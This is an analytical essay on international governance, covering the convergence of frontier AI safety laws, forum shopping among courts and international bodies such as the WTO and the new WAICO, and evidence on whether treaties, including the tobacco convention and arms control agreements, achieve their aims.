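Bans only partly explain why nobody has confirmed the birth of a human clone. Human cloning would also be very risky. When scientists in Shanghai cloned monkeys from fetal cells in 2018, they transferred 79 embryos to 21 surrogate mothers and got two surviving infants. Few people have a strong reason to want human cloning, either. Frontier AI is much harder to restrain because companies expect to earn enormous sums from it and governments want it for their armed forces.

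### Convergence on frontier AI

AI rules have also begun to converge without a treaty. CSIS compared nine texts: six American state laws and bills, the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, a proposal by Anthropic, and the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 20 companies signed in 2024. Under all nine, developers should have a safety framework, publish at least a summary of it, assess dangerous capabilities and take measures to reduce the risks. Most of the laws and bills also require incident reports, although deadlines differ. The two voluntary texts are less demanding.

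According to CSIS, the Brussels effect explains little of this convergence, which it calls "coevolution". President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a computing threshold that became the reference point for most state bills and for the EU's negotiators. Some people also worked on more than one text. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio publicly supported California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, and then chaired a working group on the EU's code. The same few companies commented on the drafts in each place.

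Copying a rule can make it more durable. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*), but the order's threshold survives in the laws of California and New York. A treaty would have bound the American government more firmly, but none existed.

The texts differ much more on what they regulate. All the American ones cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and serious crimes that a model commits with little human control. Most also cover loss of control over the model. The EU adds large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, so a developer may have to assess a model's ability to manipulate voters under EU rules but not under California's.

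Thresholds differ as well. The EU and California both count computing operations, though California's threshold is ten times the one for the EU's strictest duties. Michigan's bill would instead cover a model that cost more than $5 million in computing if its developer had spent over $100 million on models in the previous year. This test seems partly aimed at catching cheap but capable models such as DeepSeek's R1. Even identical thresholds would depend on companies' honesty. Ansari points out that regulators rely on developers' reported computing figures and have no independent technical means of checking them.

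### Experiment and imitation

The experiments by American states that CSIS welcomes have advantages. A mistake in one state's law affects fewer people than a mistake in a treaty, and other states can avoid repeating it. Of the three states with frontier AI laws, only Illinois requires independent audits, so in a few years researchers may be able to compare its results with those of the other two.

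So far, however, these experiments have mostly tested what legislators will pass. California's SB 1047 included a shutdown requirement, and an early version of New York's law would have barred developers from releasing models that posed too high a risk. Neither provision became law, so nobody knows whether either would have prevented accidents. New York's governor signed its law in December 2025, before California's SB 53 had taken effect, so New York could not have learned from California's results. CSIS suggests that SB 53 created a "lock-in effect", with later bills moving quickly towards its narrower disclosure duties.

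Many states can adopt the same law on little evidence. Suppose a proposed law is as likely to work as not, and each state's own research gives the right answer 70% of the time. States decide in turn, and each can see what earlier states chose but not how the law performed. If the first two states find the law promising, both adopt it. A third state whose own research is negative now has two positive findings and one negative, which still implies a 70% chance that the law works, so it adopts the law too. Every later state is in the same position, and fifty states may end up with a law based on the research of two. If the law does not work, there is a 9% chance (0.3 × 0.3) that the first two states will both be misled and the rest will follow. Publishing results, including incident data, would let later states correct the mistake.

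The rules that have spread are also modest. CSIS describes them as a minimum that the parties involved could accept. A company can publish a safety framework and still manage its risks badly. CSIS cites a rating by the nonprofit SaferAI in which the best company scored only 34% for risk management maturity.

Congress could turn the shared minimum into national law. A bipartisan draft of June 2026, the Great American AI Act, used the same main elements as the state laws but would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. The same week, OpenAI proposed what it called "reverse federalism", which *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes as writing recent and pending state laws into federal law. Either approach would extend the rules to developers in every American state, but a suspension would also prevent states from testing stricter rules.

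None of these laws entitles one state to demand restraint from another, and no international body evaluates how California or the EU enforces its rules. This matters most when restraint requires a large sacrifice and most of the benefit goes to other countries. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Mythos model to selected organisations because the model could find security flaws in software. CSIS notes that no authority could have compelled that decision. A government that gave itself the power to compel it would still have no assurance that other countries would hold back similar models.

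## How do states and firms exploit a choice of venue?

Even when countries' laws become more alike, several courts, regulators or international bodies can often deal with the same matter. Forum shopping means choosing the one most likely to give the desired result. The term covers three distinct practices.

Private litigants and governments both choose where to bring disputes. In 2015 patent owners filed more than 40% of American patent suits in one federal district in eastern Texas, which had a reputation for favouring them. The Supreme Court stopped most of this in 2017 by narrowing the rules on where patent owners could sue. In 2001 Ireland started two arbitrations against Britain over a plant at Sellafield that made reactor fuel from plutonium and uranium, one under a treaty on the north-east Atlantic and the other under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. It lost the first, and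 dropped the second after the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2006 that Ireland had broken EU law by taking a dispute with another member state outside the EU's own courts.

Companies can engage in regulatory arbitrage by choosing their regulator, sometimes without relocating. In 2007 the American mortgage lender Countrywide switched to a different federal supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, by exchanging its national bank charter for a savings bank charter. The office got its income from fees paid by the institutions it supervised, so it had a reason to attract them. Congress voted to abolish the office in 2010, after several of the largest institutions it supervised had failed.

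States choose among international bodies, and they have more freedom than litigants or companies because they also write the rules. A government that dislikes every existing body can try to found a new one.

### Regime complexes

Scholars of international relations use "regime" to mean the rules and procedures that states expect one another to follow on a subject. A regime complex is a group of regimes that overlap on one subject, with none having authority over the others. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) define a regime complex as a network of at least three regimes whose memberships overlap and whose interactions may cause problems.

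One example comes from environmental law, which has hundreds of separate agreements. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol encouraged manufacturers to replace ozone-depleting chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases. Climate negotiators wanted to cut the same gases, but no body had the authority to settle the conflict. Governments did not agree to phase down hydrofluorocarbons under the Montreal Protocol until 2016.

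Governments can try to change a rule by moving negotiations or standard-setting from one international body to another with an overlapping remit, a strategy Laurence Helfer (2004) described in *Regime Shifting*. The new body may have different members or voting rules, or may let governments trade concessions on one subject for gains on another. Dissatisfied states can also create a rival body, as Julia Morse and Robert Keohane (2014) described in *Contested Multilateralism*. Germany, for instance, led the founding of the International Renewable Energy Agency in 2009 because it thought the International Energy Agency gave renewables too little attention.

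### A dispute over genetically modified crops

Between 1999 and 2003 the EU approved no new genetically modified crops. In May 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina, which all exported such crops, complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO).

Two treaties treat scientific uncertainty about imports differently. A WTO agreement on food safety and animal and plant health lets a country restrict imports if the restriction is based on a scientific risk assessment. If the evidence is insufficient, the country may take only provisional measures. The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, adopted in 2000, lets a country refuse a living modified organism even when scientists are unsure whether it would cause harm. Its negotiators foresaw a conflict with trade law but did not resolve it. Under its preamble, the protocol leaves existing treaty rights unchanged but is not subordinate to other treaties.

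The complainants had good reasons to prefer the WTO. It could hear the case without the EU's consent and authorise trade retaliation if the EU ignored the ruling. The Cartagena Protocol relied mainly on negotiation and conciliation, and none of the three complainants had ratified it.

In September 2006 a WTO panel ruled largely in their favour. It found that the EU had delayed approvals without justification and that six EU countries had banned particular products without an adequate risk assessment. The panel did not decide whether genetically modified crops are safe. It also refused to take the Cartagena Protocol into account, because not all WTO members had joined it. On that reasoning, an environmental treaty will almost never affect a WTO ruling, since very few treaties include every WTO member.

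The choice of venue therefore decided which rules applied, but it had much less effect on European farming. The EU had resumed approving genetically modified crops in 2004, mostly for import, and since 2015 it has let each member state ban growing them on its own territory.

### Why the easiest win may not be the best

In *Overlapping Institutions, Forum Shopping, and Dispute Settlement in International Trade* (2007), Marc Busch studied trade disputes that a government could take to either the WTO or a regional tribunal. He argued that complainants consider later disputes as well as the present one. WTO rulings do not formally bind later panels, but panels usually follow them, so a victory at the WTO can help a government in later disputes with many countries, while a regional ruling matters only among the region's members.

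Suppose a government values winning a case at 10. It has an 80% chance of winning before a regional tribunal, so that case is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. Its chance at the WTO is 60%, but if a WTO precedent would be worth another 5 in future disputes, the WTO case is worth 0.6 × 15 = 9 and is the better choice. If the government uses similar trade barriers itself, however, other countries could turn the precedent against it. If the precedent's net value is therefore −5, the WTO case is worth only 0.6 × (10 − 5) = 3, and the regional tribunal is the better choice.

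Busch illustrated the argument with two disputes. Mexico used the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) to challenge American duties on brooms. The United States went to the WTO to challenge Canada's treatment of American magazines, and won in 1997. Under NAFTA, Canada could have used an exemption for cultural industries, so the legal rules gave the United States another reason to choose the WTO. Two disputes are too few to show how often governments follow this reasoning.

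The value of a venue can also change. The WTO's appeal body stopped functioning in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges. A government that loses before a panel can now often prevent a binding result by appealing to a body that cannot hear the case.

### How patent rules moved

The dispute over intellectual property involved a longer sequence of moves. Developing countries raised the subject at the UN Conference on Trade and Development, where they were influential. According to Cihon and colleagues, rich countries tried to move it to the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), and later took it to the trade system although developing countries protested.

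Rich countries were dissatisfied with WIPO because developing countries had used their majority there in the early 1980s to demand looser patent rules, and because WIPO's treaties had no effective enforcement. In 1986 the United States, Europe and Japan, encouraged by companies such as Pfizer and IBM, brought intellectual property into a new round of trade talks. The talks let them offer access to their markets for textiles and farm products in return for stricter patent rules. The resulting agreement, TRIPS, took effect with the WTO in 1995. It required members to grant 20-year patents, including on medicines, although poorer countries had more time to comply.

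The HIV epidemic then gave developing countries and health campaigners a strong reason to move the issue again. In 1999 they persuaded the World Health Organization's members to have it examine how trade agreements affected access to medicines. They also raised the subject in UN human rights bodies. Helfer argued that such moves let weaker states develop competing norms in friendlier forums and then bring them back to the WTO. This is roughly what happened. In November 2001 WTO ministers declared in Doha that TRIPS should not prevent members from protecting public health, and in 2003 the WTO let countries without drug factories import generic copies of patented medicines.

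The practical gains were smaller than the declaration suggested. Only one country, Rwanda, is known to have imported medicines under the 2003 arrangement in its first two decades. Meanwhile, the United States and the EU wrote stricter patent rules into bilateral trade agreements, where small countries negotiate without allies.

### Who gains from the choice?

Eyal Benvenisti and George Downs (2007) argued in *The Empire's New Clothes* that powerful states benefit from fragmentation and help to maintain it. Weak states' main advantage is their number, but they need to meet regularly in one place to form coalitions and trade votes across subjects. Powerful states can make this harder by choosing narrow agreements, one-off negotiations and organisations without independent officials or judges. If a body becomes too responsive to weak states, powerful states can take the subject to another body.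 Fragmentation also makes it hard to show that anyone intended the result.

In Helfer's history of drug patents, weak states play a larger role, since they used the same technique to escape a hostile venue. The landmine ban also came from a change of venue. Talks under a UN weapons convention that works by consensus failed to produce a ban in 1996, so Canada invited willing governments to negotiate separately. They signed a treaty in Ottawa in December 1997, and more than 160 states eventually joined, but the United States, Russia and China did not. A move like this can create a strict rule quickly, but for a dangerous technology the rule achieves little if the states that have the technology stay out.

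Some scholars think competition can improve international bodies, because a body that neglects a subject may attract a rival. The International Energy Agency expanded its work on renewables after Germany and others founded the International Renewable Energy Agency, although falling prices for solar and wind power would have been a reason to do so anyway.

On balance, the record fits Benvenisti and Downs better. Cihon and colleagues note that the United States led most of the successful moves between venues. A state with a large market can offer something in return for agreement at the new venue, and it has enough diplomats to attend many meetings. Weak states have succeeded mainly when they had a large coalition and public sympathy, and even then powerful states could often switch venues again.

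### One AI body or many?

The debate about a central AI body started soon after a small case of forum shopping. In 2018 Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI. The United States blocked the idea at the G7 in 2019, and the negotiations moved to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Fifteen founding members, including the United States, launched the resulting body, the Global Partnership on AI, in 2020. The move got around the US veto but did not resolve the disagreement behind it. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) found in *Global AI governance* that the partnership had made little progress towards agreement on meaningful measures.

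In 2020 Cihon and colleagues examined the history of trade, environmental and security institutions to see whether AI should have one central body. They found two main arguments in favour. The first is that a central body has more influence. Environmental negotiators, for example, have avoided trade measures for fear of conflict with the WTO. The second is that it is cheaper, especially for small states and charities that can't send people to dozens of meetings.

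One argument against a central body is that negotiations among many parties are slow. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on tariff cuts of 26%. In the trade round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on cuts of 38%. Once a central body exists, it may fail to adapt, or companies may gain too much influence over it, and it can then hinder better efforts. It also has to choose between strict rules and wide membership. Cihon and colleagues cite the Paris climate agreement, in which negotiators weakened the legal obligations so that the United States could join without a Senate vote.

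They reached no general conclusion about forum shopping. Campaigners frustrated by slow UN talks on autonomous weapons had threatened to start a separate process like the one on landmines. A separate process might speed up a ban, but it could also produce a weak agreement or more forum shopping. They advised governments to monitor whether AI bodies contradict one another, whether they coordinate, and whether they fill gaps. They also warned that a badly designed central institution could be worse than fragmentation.

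AI governance has remained fragmented since then. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) described it as strongly decentralised and cited a Council of Europe inventory of AI initiatives from 2015 to 2021, which listed 166 by international organisations and 154 by national authorities.

Roberts and colleagues thought an ambitious new body was unrealistic, because governments see AI as a source of economic and military advantage and existing institutions struggle to agree. They recommended coordinating existing bodies better and giving them more resources. The Bennett School's *Moving Beyond Competition* (2026), which draws on 714 international policy documents, similarly recommends cooperation on one subject at a time instead of a comprehensive agreement.

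Luciano Floridi, who co-wrote the 2024 article by Roberts and colleagues, takes a gloomier view of fragmentation in his later *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*. He argues that the actors best able to unite the system have the least reason to do so, because overlapping bodies let them choose the forum and norms they prefer. If he is right, coordination will not improve by itself, and powerful states will resist attempts to impose it. A post on the legal blog Völkerrechtsblog goes much further, proposing a treaty body that could harmonise safety standards and monitor compliance.

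Roberts and colleagues also point out that so few countries can develop and regulate advanced AI that an agreement between China, the EU and the United States might be enough to reduce the main risks. In that case, the number of AI bodies matters less than whether these three take part in the same one.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Not all states are in the newest venue, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes it as an independent organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter.

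More countries signed within weeks. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists 37 members, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Vietnam, but not the United States or any EU country. By November there were 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026), a Chinese report of a foreign ministry briefing.

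The WAICO agreement needs only three ratifications to enter into force. Magliveras (2026) explains that a council of all members will decide by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting, and that two thirds of the members must attend. If all 38 founding members ratify, at least 26 must attend. A decision would then need 18 votes if only 26 members voted, and 26 votes if all 38 did. If only three ratify, two could hold a meeting, and Magliveras warns that WAICO would then amount to a bilateral arrangement.

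WAICO covers only civilian AI. Its functions include training, matching countries that need AI services with suppliers, supporting open-source software, and aligning governance rules and technical standards. None involves inspecting developers or restricting dangerous models. A state that joined to avoid strict international safety rules would gain little now, because hardly any such rules exist elsewhere.

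WAICO is a plausible example of the rival bodies that Morse and Keohane described. SESEC describes it as oriented towards developing countries and as a counterpart to the Global Partnership on AI. In *China's Pivot on Global AI*, Basu (2026) sees a wider Chinese effort to reshape the norms and institutions of AI governance. Pandaily's *China Proposes "World AI Cooperation Organization" at WAIC 2025* reports that Chinese officials reject the idea of rivalry and call WAICO a "useful supplement" to the UN. China has not abandoned the UN. In *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) describe a senior Chinese official promoting the country's role in UN-led AI frameworks two months before the signing.

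So far, China has created an alternative venue, but no government has clearly moved a particular AI dispute or negotiation to it. This is most likely to happen with technical standards. WTO rules favour national regulations based on international standards, so a WAICO standard could help a member defend its AI rules against a trade complaint. But the standard might not count as international. In a 2012 case about dolphin-safe tuna labels, the WTO's appeal body held that a standard did not qualify because countries could join the organisation that set it only by invitation. WAICO is open to all states in principle, but its council must approve new members. A WTO panel would have to decide whether that is open enough.

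### Summit declarations

Governments have also issued declarations at AI summits, first at Bletchley in 2023 and then in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Each host could set its own agenda, and the emphasis moved from catastrophic risks at Bletchley towards economic opportunity and wider access to AI. In February 2025 the United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration.

Floridi compares this to inflation and argues that each new declaration has less influence because nobody enforces the earlier ones. He separates soft law that leads towards binding rules from soft law that replaces them. Signs of the first kind are a review date, a timetable for a binding agreement, duties for named actors and monitoring. By these tests, he finds that the summit declarations mostly replace binding rules. The Seoul summit fits his argument less well in one respect, because companies there promised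 to publish safety frameworks, and California, New York and Illinois later made such frameworks compulsory.

The declarations let governments forum shop, since each can cite whichever text suits it. But the United States and Britain were not forum shopping merely by refusing to sign in Paris, because they gave up nothing enforceable and did not take the same negotiation to another body.

Cihon and colleagues observed in 2020 that leading AI companies sent representatives to the OECD's expert group on AI but did not seem to give UN meetings the same priority. The companies may have favoured the OECD because they expected to have more influence there, or simply because they found its work more useful.

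### Sandboxes under the EU AI Act

In a regulatory sandbox, a company tests a new product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. Britain's financial regulator opened the first sandbox for financial technology in 2016. The original EU AI Act required every member state to set up at least one for AI by August 2026, mainly to help companies prepare high-risk systems for the market.

Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, warns that national authorities may interpret the Act differently, which could lead to "sandbox arbitrage". A company could look for the sandbox authority with the most lenient reading of the rules and then sell its product across the EU. Other member states must recognise its participation in the sandbox, and it is protected from fines under the Act if it follows the authority's guidance in good faith. Governments have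 a reason to compete for such companies because, as Ahern notes, they hope sandboxes will attract AI businesses.

But companies gain only a limited advantage from shopping among sandboxes. Ahern explains that a sandbox authority can't relax the Act's requirements for a participant, and that completing the programme doesn't create a legal presumption that the product complies. Companies may also worry about revealing confidential information. Many could prefer to follow official technical standards, which do create that presumption. Ahern presents arbitrage as a future risk and cites no company that has practised it.

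Developers of frontier models have even less to gain from seeking a lenient national regulator, because the AI Office supervises the general-purpose models themselves for the whole EU. Under EU privacy law, by contrast, the authority in the country of a company's main European base usually takes the lead. Google, Meta and Apple all have that base in Ireland, and privacy campaigners have long accused the Irish regulator of being too slow to act against them. But Ireland's low corporate taxes attracted companies before the current privacy law existed, so their location alone does not show that they were seeking a lenient regulator.

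## How often do treaties achieve their aims?

A treaty only matters if it changes how states behave. Researchers cannot observe what states would have done without the treaty, so they have to estimate it, usually from earlier years or from states that did not join.

### A meta-analysis of 82 studies

The first attempt to do this across all fields was a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies statistically. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, summarise the work, which their team published in the journal PNAS in 2022. The team searched about 24,000 records for quantitative evaluations of treaties between more than two countries, and found 224. Only 82 gave enough detail to pool, and the analysis covered 53 treaties, as Poirier explained in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*

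These studies measured different things, including trade, child labour and human rights ratings. To compare them, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is normally the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of its uncertainty). If a treaty appears to reduce child labour by 2 percentage points and the standard error is 1 point, Z is 2. A value above about 2 is unlikely to arise by chance.

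Only trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. In the other five fields (environment, human rights, humanitarian, maritime and security), the team found no significant effect in the intended direction. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which preceded the WTO, was associated with two of the largest social benefits in the data: less child labour and easier migration to new member countries. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, including an increase in child labour.

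The study also compared four design features in the five fields where treaties had done badly. Treaties with enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, had better results. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency rules made no measurable difference. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement.

Treaties negotiated in smaller forums seemed to have larger effects, and Poirier mentioned groups of fewer than about five countries. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiators in large forums weaken a treaty's terms to reach consensus. More surprisingly, the effects were largest when researchers measured them from the date of signing, much smaller from ratification, and absent from entry into force, according to Hoffman in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. The team concluded that negotiation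 itself may change governments' behaviour more than the legal obligation does.

### What an average can hide

Some treaties may have worked even when the pooled effect is near zero. Suppose nine treaties achieve nothing and a tenth cuts the harm it targets by 80%. The average reduction is 8%, with a 95% margin of error of about 18 points either way, so a researcher would report no statistically significant effect.

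The Montreal Protocol may have achieved its aims. States have phased out nearly all the ozone-depleting chemicals it covers, and Rooper (2024), in *An International Climate Success Story*, reports the first recorded fall in atmospheric levels of HCFCs, which manufacturers had used as temporary substitutes. Even so, the treaty's own contribution is disputed. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that states would have made about the same early cuts voluntarily.

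Another problem is that Z-statistics depend on the precision of an estimate as well as the size of the effect. If two treaties each reduce child labour by 2 points, but the standard error is 1 point in one study and half a point in the other, their Z-statistics are 2 and 4. Unless researchers correct for this, a treaty can score well because more data is available on it. This could favour trade treaties, since economists have more data on trade than on almost any other subject of negotiation.

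The sample is also small and far from random. States have made more than 250,000 treaties, but most are minor or bilateral, so the 53 in the sample are a larger share of the important ones than that total suggests. Researchers also tend to evaluate treaties whose results they can count. This is a particular problem for security treaties, because there are few of them and success often means that something never happened. Researchers have studied the Non-Proliferation Treaty statistically, but the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections to supply comparable data.

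Human rights ratings can mislead in a different way. The political scientist Christopher Fariss has argued that monitors such as Amnesty International look harder for abuses than they used to and judge them more strictly, so a country's rating can get worse while its conduct improves. After adjusting for this, he found that states with more ratified human rights treaties tended to respect human rights more. This casts doubt on some of the harm that the meta-analysis attributes to the children's convention, though it doesn't explain the rise in child labour. Nearly every state has joined that convention, so researchers have hardly any non-members to compare with members.

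The good results for trade and finance also call for some caution. In 2004 the economist Andrew Rose found little evidence that members of the WTO traded more than other countries. Arvind Subramanian and Shang-Jin Wei later found that membership had a large effect, but mainly on the imports of rich countries, which had cut their tariffs most. Iwasaki and co-authors pooled 1,099 estimates of how treaties affect foreign investment. All types of treaty seemed to increase it, but the effect of multilateral investment treaties disappeared once the researchers adjusted for journals' preference for publishing positive results.

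Still, trade treaties should do better, because a country that breaks its promises can lose access to its partners' markets, and the partners can impose that penalty without a court. Members of a climate treaty can't stop a country that breaks its promises from benefiting from a stable climate.

The findings about design are correlations and may have other explanations. Governments may accept enforcement mainly when they already intend to keep a promise. Small forums often consist of similar countries that want the same thing. Similarly, a government may sign a treaty when it has just decided to change its policy, in which case the decision caused both the signature and the change.

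The PNAS article *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* seems to have drawn no formal rebuttal, and others already rely on it in policy debates. For example, *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access* cites it to question treaties without enforcement. The article's title is broader than the evidence supports. Outside trade and finance, researchers have not shown that treaties usually work, so a state that proposes a new one should have a specific reason to expect it to succeed.

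### Why high compliance can mislead

States obey most of their treaties most of the time. In *On Compliance* (1993), the legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that we should expect this because governments negotiate treaties to suit their interests, officials find it easier to follow an established rule than to reconsider it every time, and most people think states should keep their promises.

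Chayes and Chayes attributed most treaty breaches to causes other than deliberate cheating. Treaty language is often unclear, so governments can disagree in good faith about what it requires. Some states lack the money, expertise or administrative control to do what they promised. Social and economic changes also take time. Sanctions are a poor remedy for these problems, as well as costly and hard to organise. Chayes and Chayes preferred clearer rules, regular reporting, help with settling disputes, and technical and financial aid. Scholars call this view the managerial school.

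Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that states had achieved high compliance with little enforcement, but objected to the conclusion that enforcement was therefore unimportant. States may comply because they write treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. Downs and colleagues called a treaty's strictness its "depth". The deeper a treaty is, the more a state can gain by cheating, and the stronger the punishment needed to prevent it.

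A treaty can be more effective than another even if fewer states comply with it. Suppose ten states each plan to release 90 tonnes of a pollutant. If a treaty limits each state to 100 tonnes, all ten will comply without changing their plans. If the limit is 60 tonnes, perhaps only seven will comply, while the other three still release 90 tonnes each. Compliance would then be 70%, but total pollution would fall from 900 tonnes to 690.

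*On Commitment Levels and Compliance Mechanisms* describes a plan to protect the Mediterranean on which countries reached consensus by removing any meaningful restriction on dumping and leaving out enforcement. Agreements that require more of states tend to have stronger enforcement. In one set of multilateral environmental agreements, the correlation between the level of commitment and the strength of enforcement was 0.74.

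Selection effects also arise because states tend to join treaties they would have complied with anyway. Members may therefore behave better than non-members even if the treaty does nothing. Political scientists have debated this in the case of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), whose members can choose when to accept a duty not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that states that had accepted this duty imposed fewer restrictions. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that IMF staff had encouraged states to accept it only when they were ready to comply, and that much of the difference therefore came from which states accepted it. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then compared states that had been similar before some of them accepted the duty, and still found that accepting it had an effect.

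The bias can also make a treaty look worse than it is. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for diplomatic rewards because they expect few consequences for violations. Members then have worse human rights records than non-members, even if the treaty does no harm.

Both schools can find support in what happened when Russia and several other former communist countries missed the Montreal Protocol's 1996 deadline for ending production and use of CFCs, the main ozone-depleting chemicals. Russia's economy had collapsed and its government had warned the other parties that it would be late, much as Chayes and Chayes would have predicted. Donors helped pay to close the factories, and Russian production ended in 2000. But the parties also restricted Russia's exports of the chemicals and made aid depend on progress.

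The meta-analysis supports Downs and colleagues on enforcement, and its results for oversight and transparency are evidence against part of the managerial programme. It did not test whether money and technical help improve compliance, which may be the strongest part of that programme. Whether enforcement or help matters more probably depends on how much a treaty requires. Poor countries that want to comply need help, but help does little when a state can gain a large advantage by breaking the rules.

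### A careful test on tobacco

The World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, which governments adopted in May 2003, is a good treaty to evaluate. It promotes policies that work well in individual countries, such as tobacco taxes and smoke-free workplaces, and by 2019 it had 181 parties. But cigarette consumption per adult had been falling worldwide since about 1985, so a further fall after 2003 would be weak evidence that the treaty worked.

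Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, therefore asked whether the decline had accelerated. They collected figures from 1970 to 2015 for 71 countries that accounted for over 95% of the world's cigarette consumption. The study was quasi-experimental, meaning they could not randomly assign countries to join the treaty and had to construct a comparison another way.

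The study used two methods. The first, an interrupted time series, used the trend before 2003 to estimate what would have happened without the treaty, and looked for a break in that trend. The second predicted each country's consumption from its economy, politics, tobacco industry and level of development, using the relationships that held before 2003. If the treaty worked, people should have smoked less than predicted.

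| Countries | Interrupted time series | Prediction model |
|---|---|---|
| World | No significant change | No significant difference |
| High-income | No significant change | Over 1,000 fewer cigarettes per adult per year |
| Europe | Faster decline | Over 1,000 fewer |
| Low- and middle-income | Slower decline | Over 500 more |
| Asia | Slower decline | Over 500 more |

In 2008, adults worldwide smoked an average of about 150 more cigarettes each than predicted, but only a difference above 364 would have been significant at the usual 95% level. Hoffman and colleagues got similar results when they measured from the start of negotiations in 1999, or from the year the treaty became binding on each country.

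More surprisingly, consumption fell below the prediction in rich countries and rose above it in poorer ones. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that tobacco companies may have responded to stricter rules in rich countries by moving their marketing and lobbying to countries with weaker ones. If so, the treaty could have helped some people and harmed others. But rising incomes in Asia also made cigarettes more affordable, and countries joining the European Union had to adopt strict tobacco rules whatever the treaty required. The study can't separate these causes. The two methods also give different results for high-income countries as a group, so that finding is less certain than the one for Europe.

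*Reductions in smoking due to ratification of the Framework Convention*, a later study by Paraje, Flores Munoz and colleagues (2024), reached a more favourable conclusion. It compared trends before and after the treaty in 170 countries, excluding China. It measured smoking among people under 25, who are most likely to start, and quitting among people aged 45 to 59. Scimex's *WHO's tobacco treaty linked to drop in young smokers* gives the results as about 24 million fewer young smokers and 2 million more people quitting.

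Both findings can be right. Fewer young people may start smoking while older smokers in the same country buy more cigarettes, and a fall in new smokers can take decades to have much effect on total sales. Comparisons before and after ratification may also overstate the treaty's effect, because governments may ratify when they are already becoming stricter.

Any effect of the treaty probably depends on national law. Uang, Hiilamo and Glantz found that countries adopted smoke-free laws faster after ratifying, although the effect was fading (UCSF, 2015). The treaty also helped Uruguay defend its cigarette packaging rules against a legal challenge by the tobacco company Philip Morris, which lost in 2016. Generation Without Tobacco's *Study* reports an estimate by Paraje and colleagues that 44 million young people would have been smoke-free if every country had combined ratification with high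 tobacco taxes, but only 23 countries had such taxes.

### Why arms control is rare

Treaties that states never made are missing from all these studies' counts. One would expect many more arms control treaties than exist, because two rivals that both limit their weapons can keep the same balance of power for less money. The usual explanation for their rarity is fear of cheating. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider this incomplete, because a state could let inspectors see enough to prove that it was complying. They argue that arms control is rare because inspection can also reveal what an enemy could attack.

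In their model, one state might arm and the other wants to be sure it doesn't. For an agreement to work, inspectors must be likely enough to detect cheating that it isn't worth trying, but they must not learn so much that the inspecting state would rather break the agreement and use what it has learned.

Suppose a state gains 4 from cheating on a treaty if nobody notices and loses 6 if somebody does. It will comply if the chance of detection is above 40%. If the forbidden weapon is more decisive, so that the state gains 14 from undetected cheating, the chance must be above 70%. Inspectors might achieve that only by entering military bases and recording where everything is. If any inspections that raise the chance of detection above 60% make the inspected state too vulnerable, no inspection system satisfies both sides, even though both would gain from an agreement.

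This conflict disappears if a state can monitor its rival from outside. After the First World War, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build in an open shipyard, where spies could easily see it. But civilian aircraft factories could quickly switch to making bombers, so limits on air forces would have required inspections. Britain refused inspections partly because they would have exposed how few military supplies it had. The head of its navy ministry worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard" to France, which relied on a British promise of protection.

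Cold War arms control followed a similar pattern. American and Soviet talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but the two countries agreed on limits in 1972, after satellites made it possible to count missile silos. Medium-range missiles on mobile launchers were harder to count. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", but then realised it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive factories. The 1987 treaty that banned these missiles instead allowed permanent monitoring at one missile plant in each country. The Americans devised a sensor that could recognise a banned missile leaving the Soviet plant without revealing the design of permitted ones.

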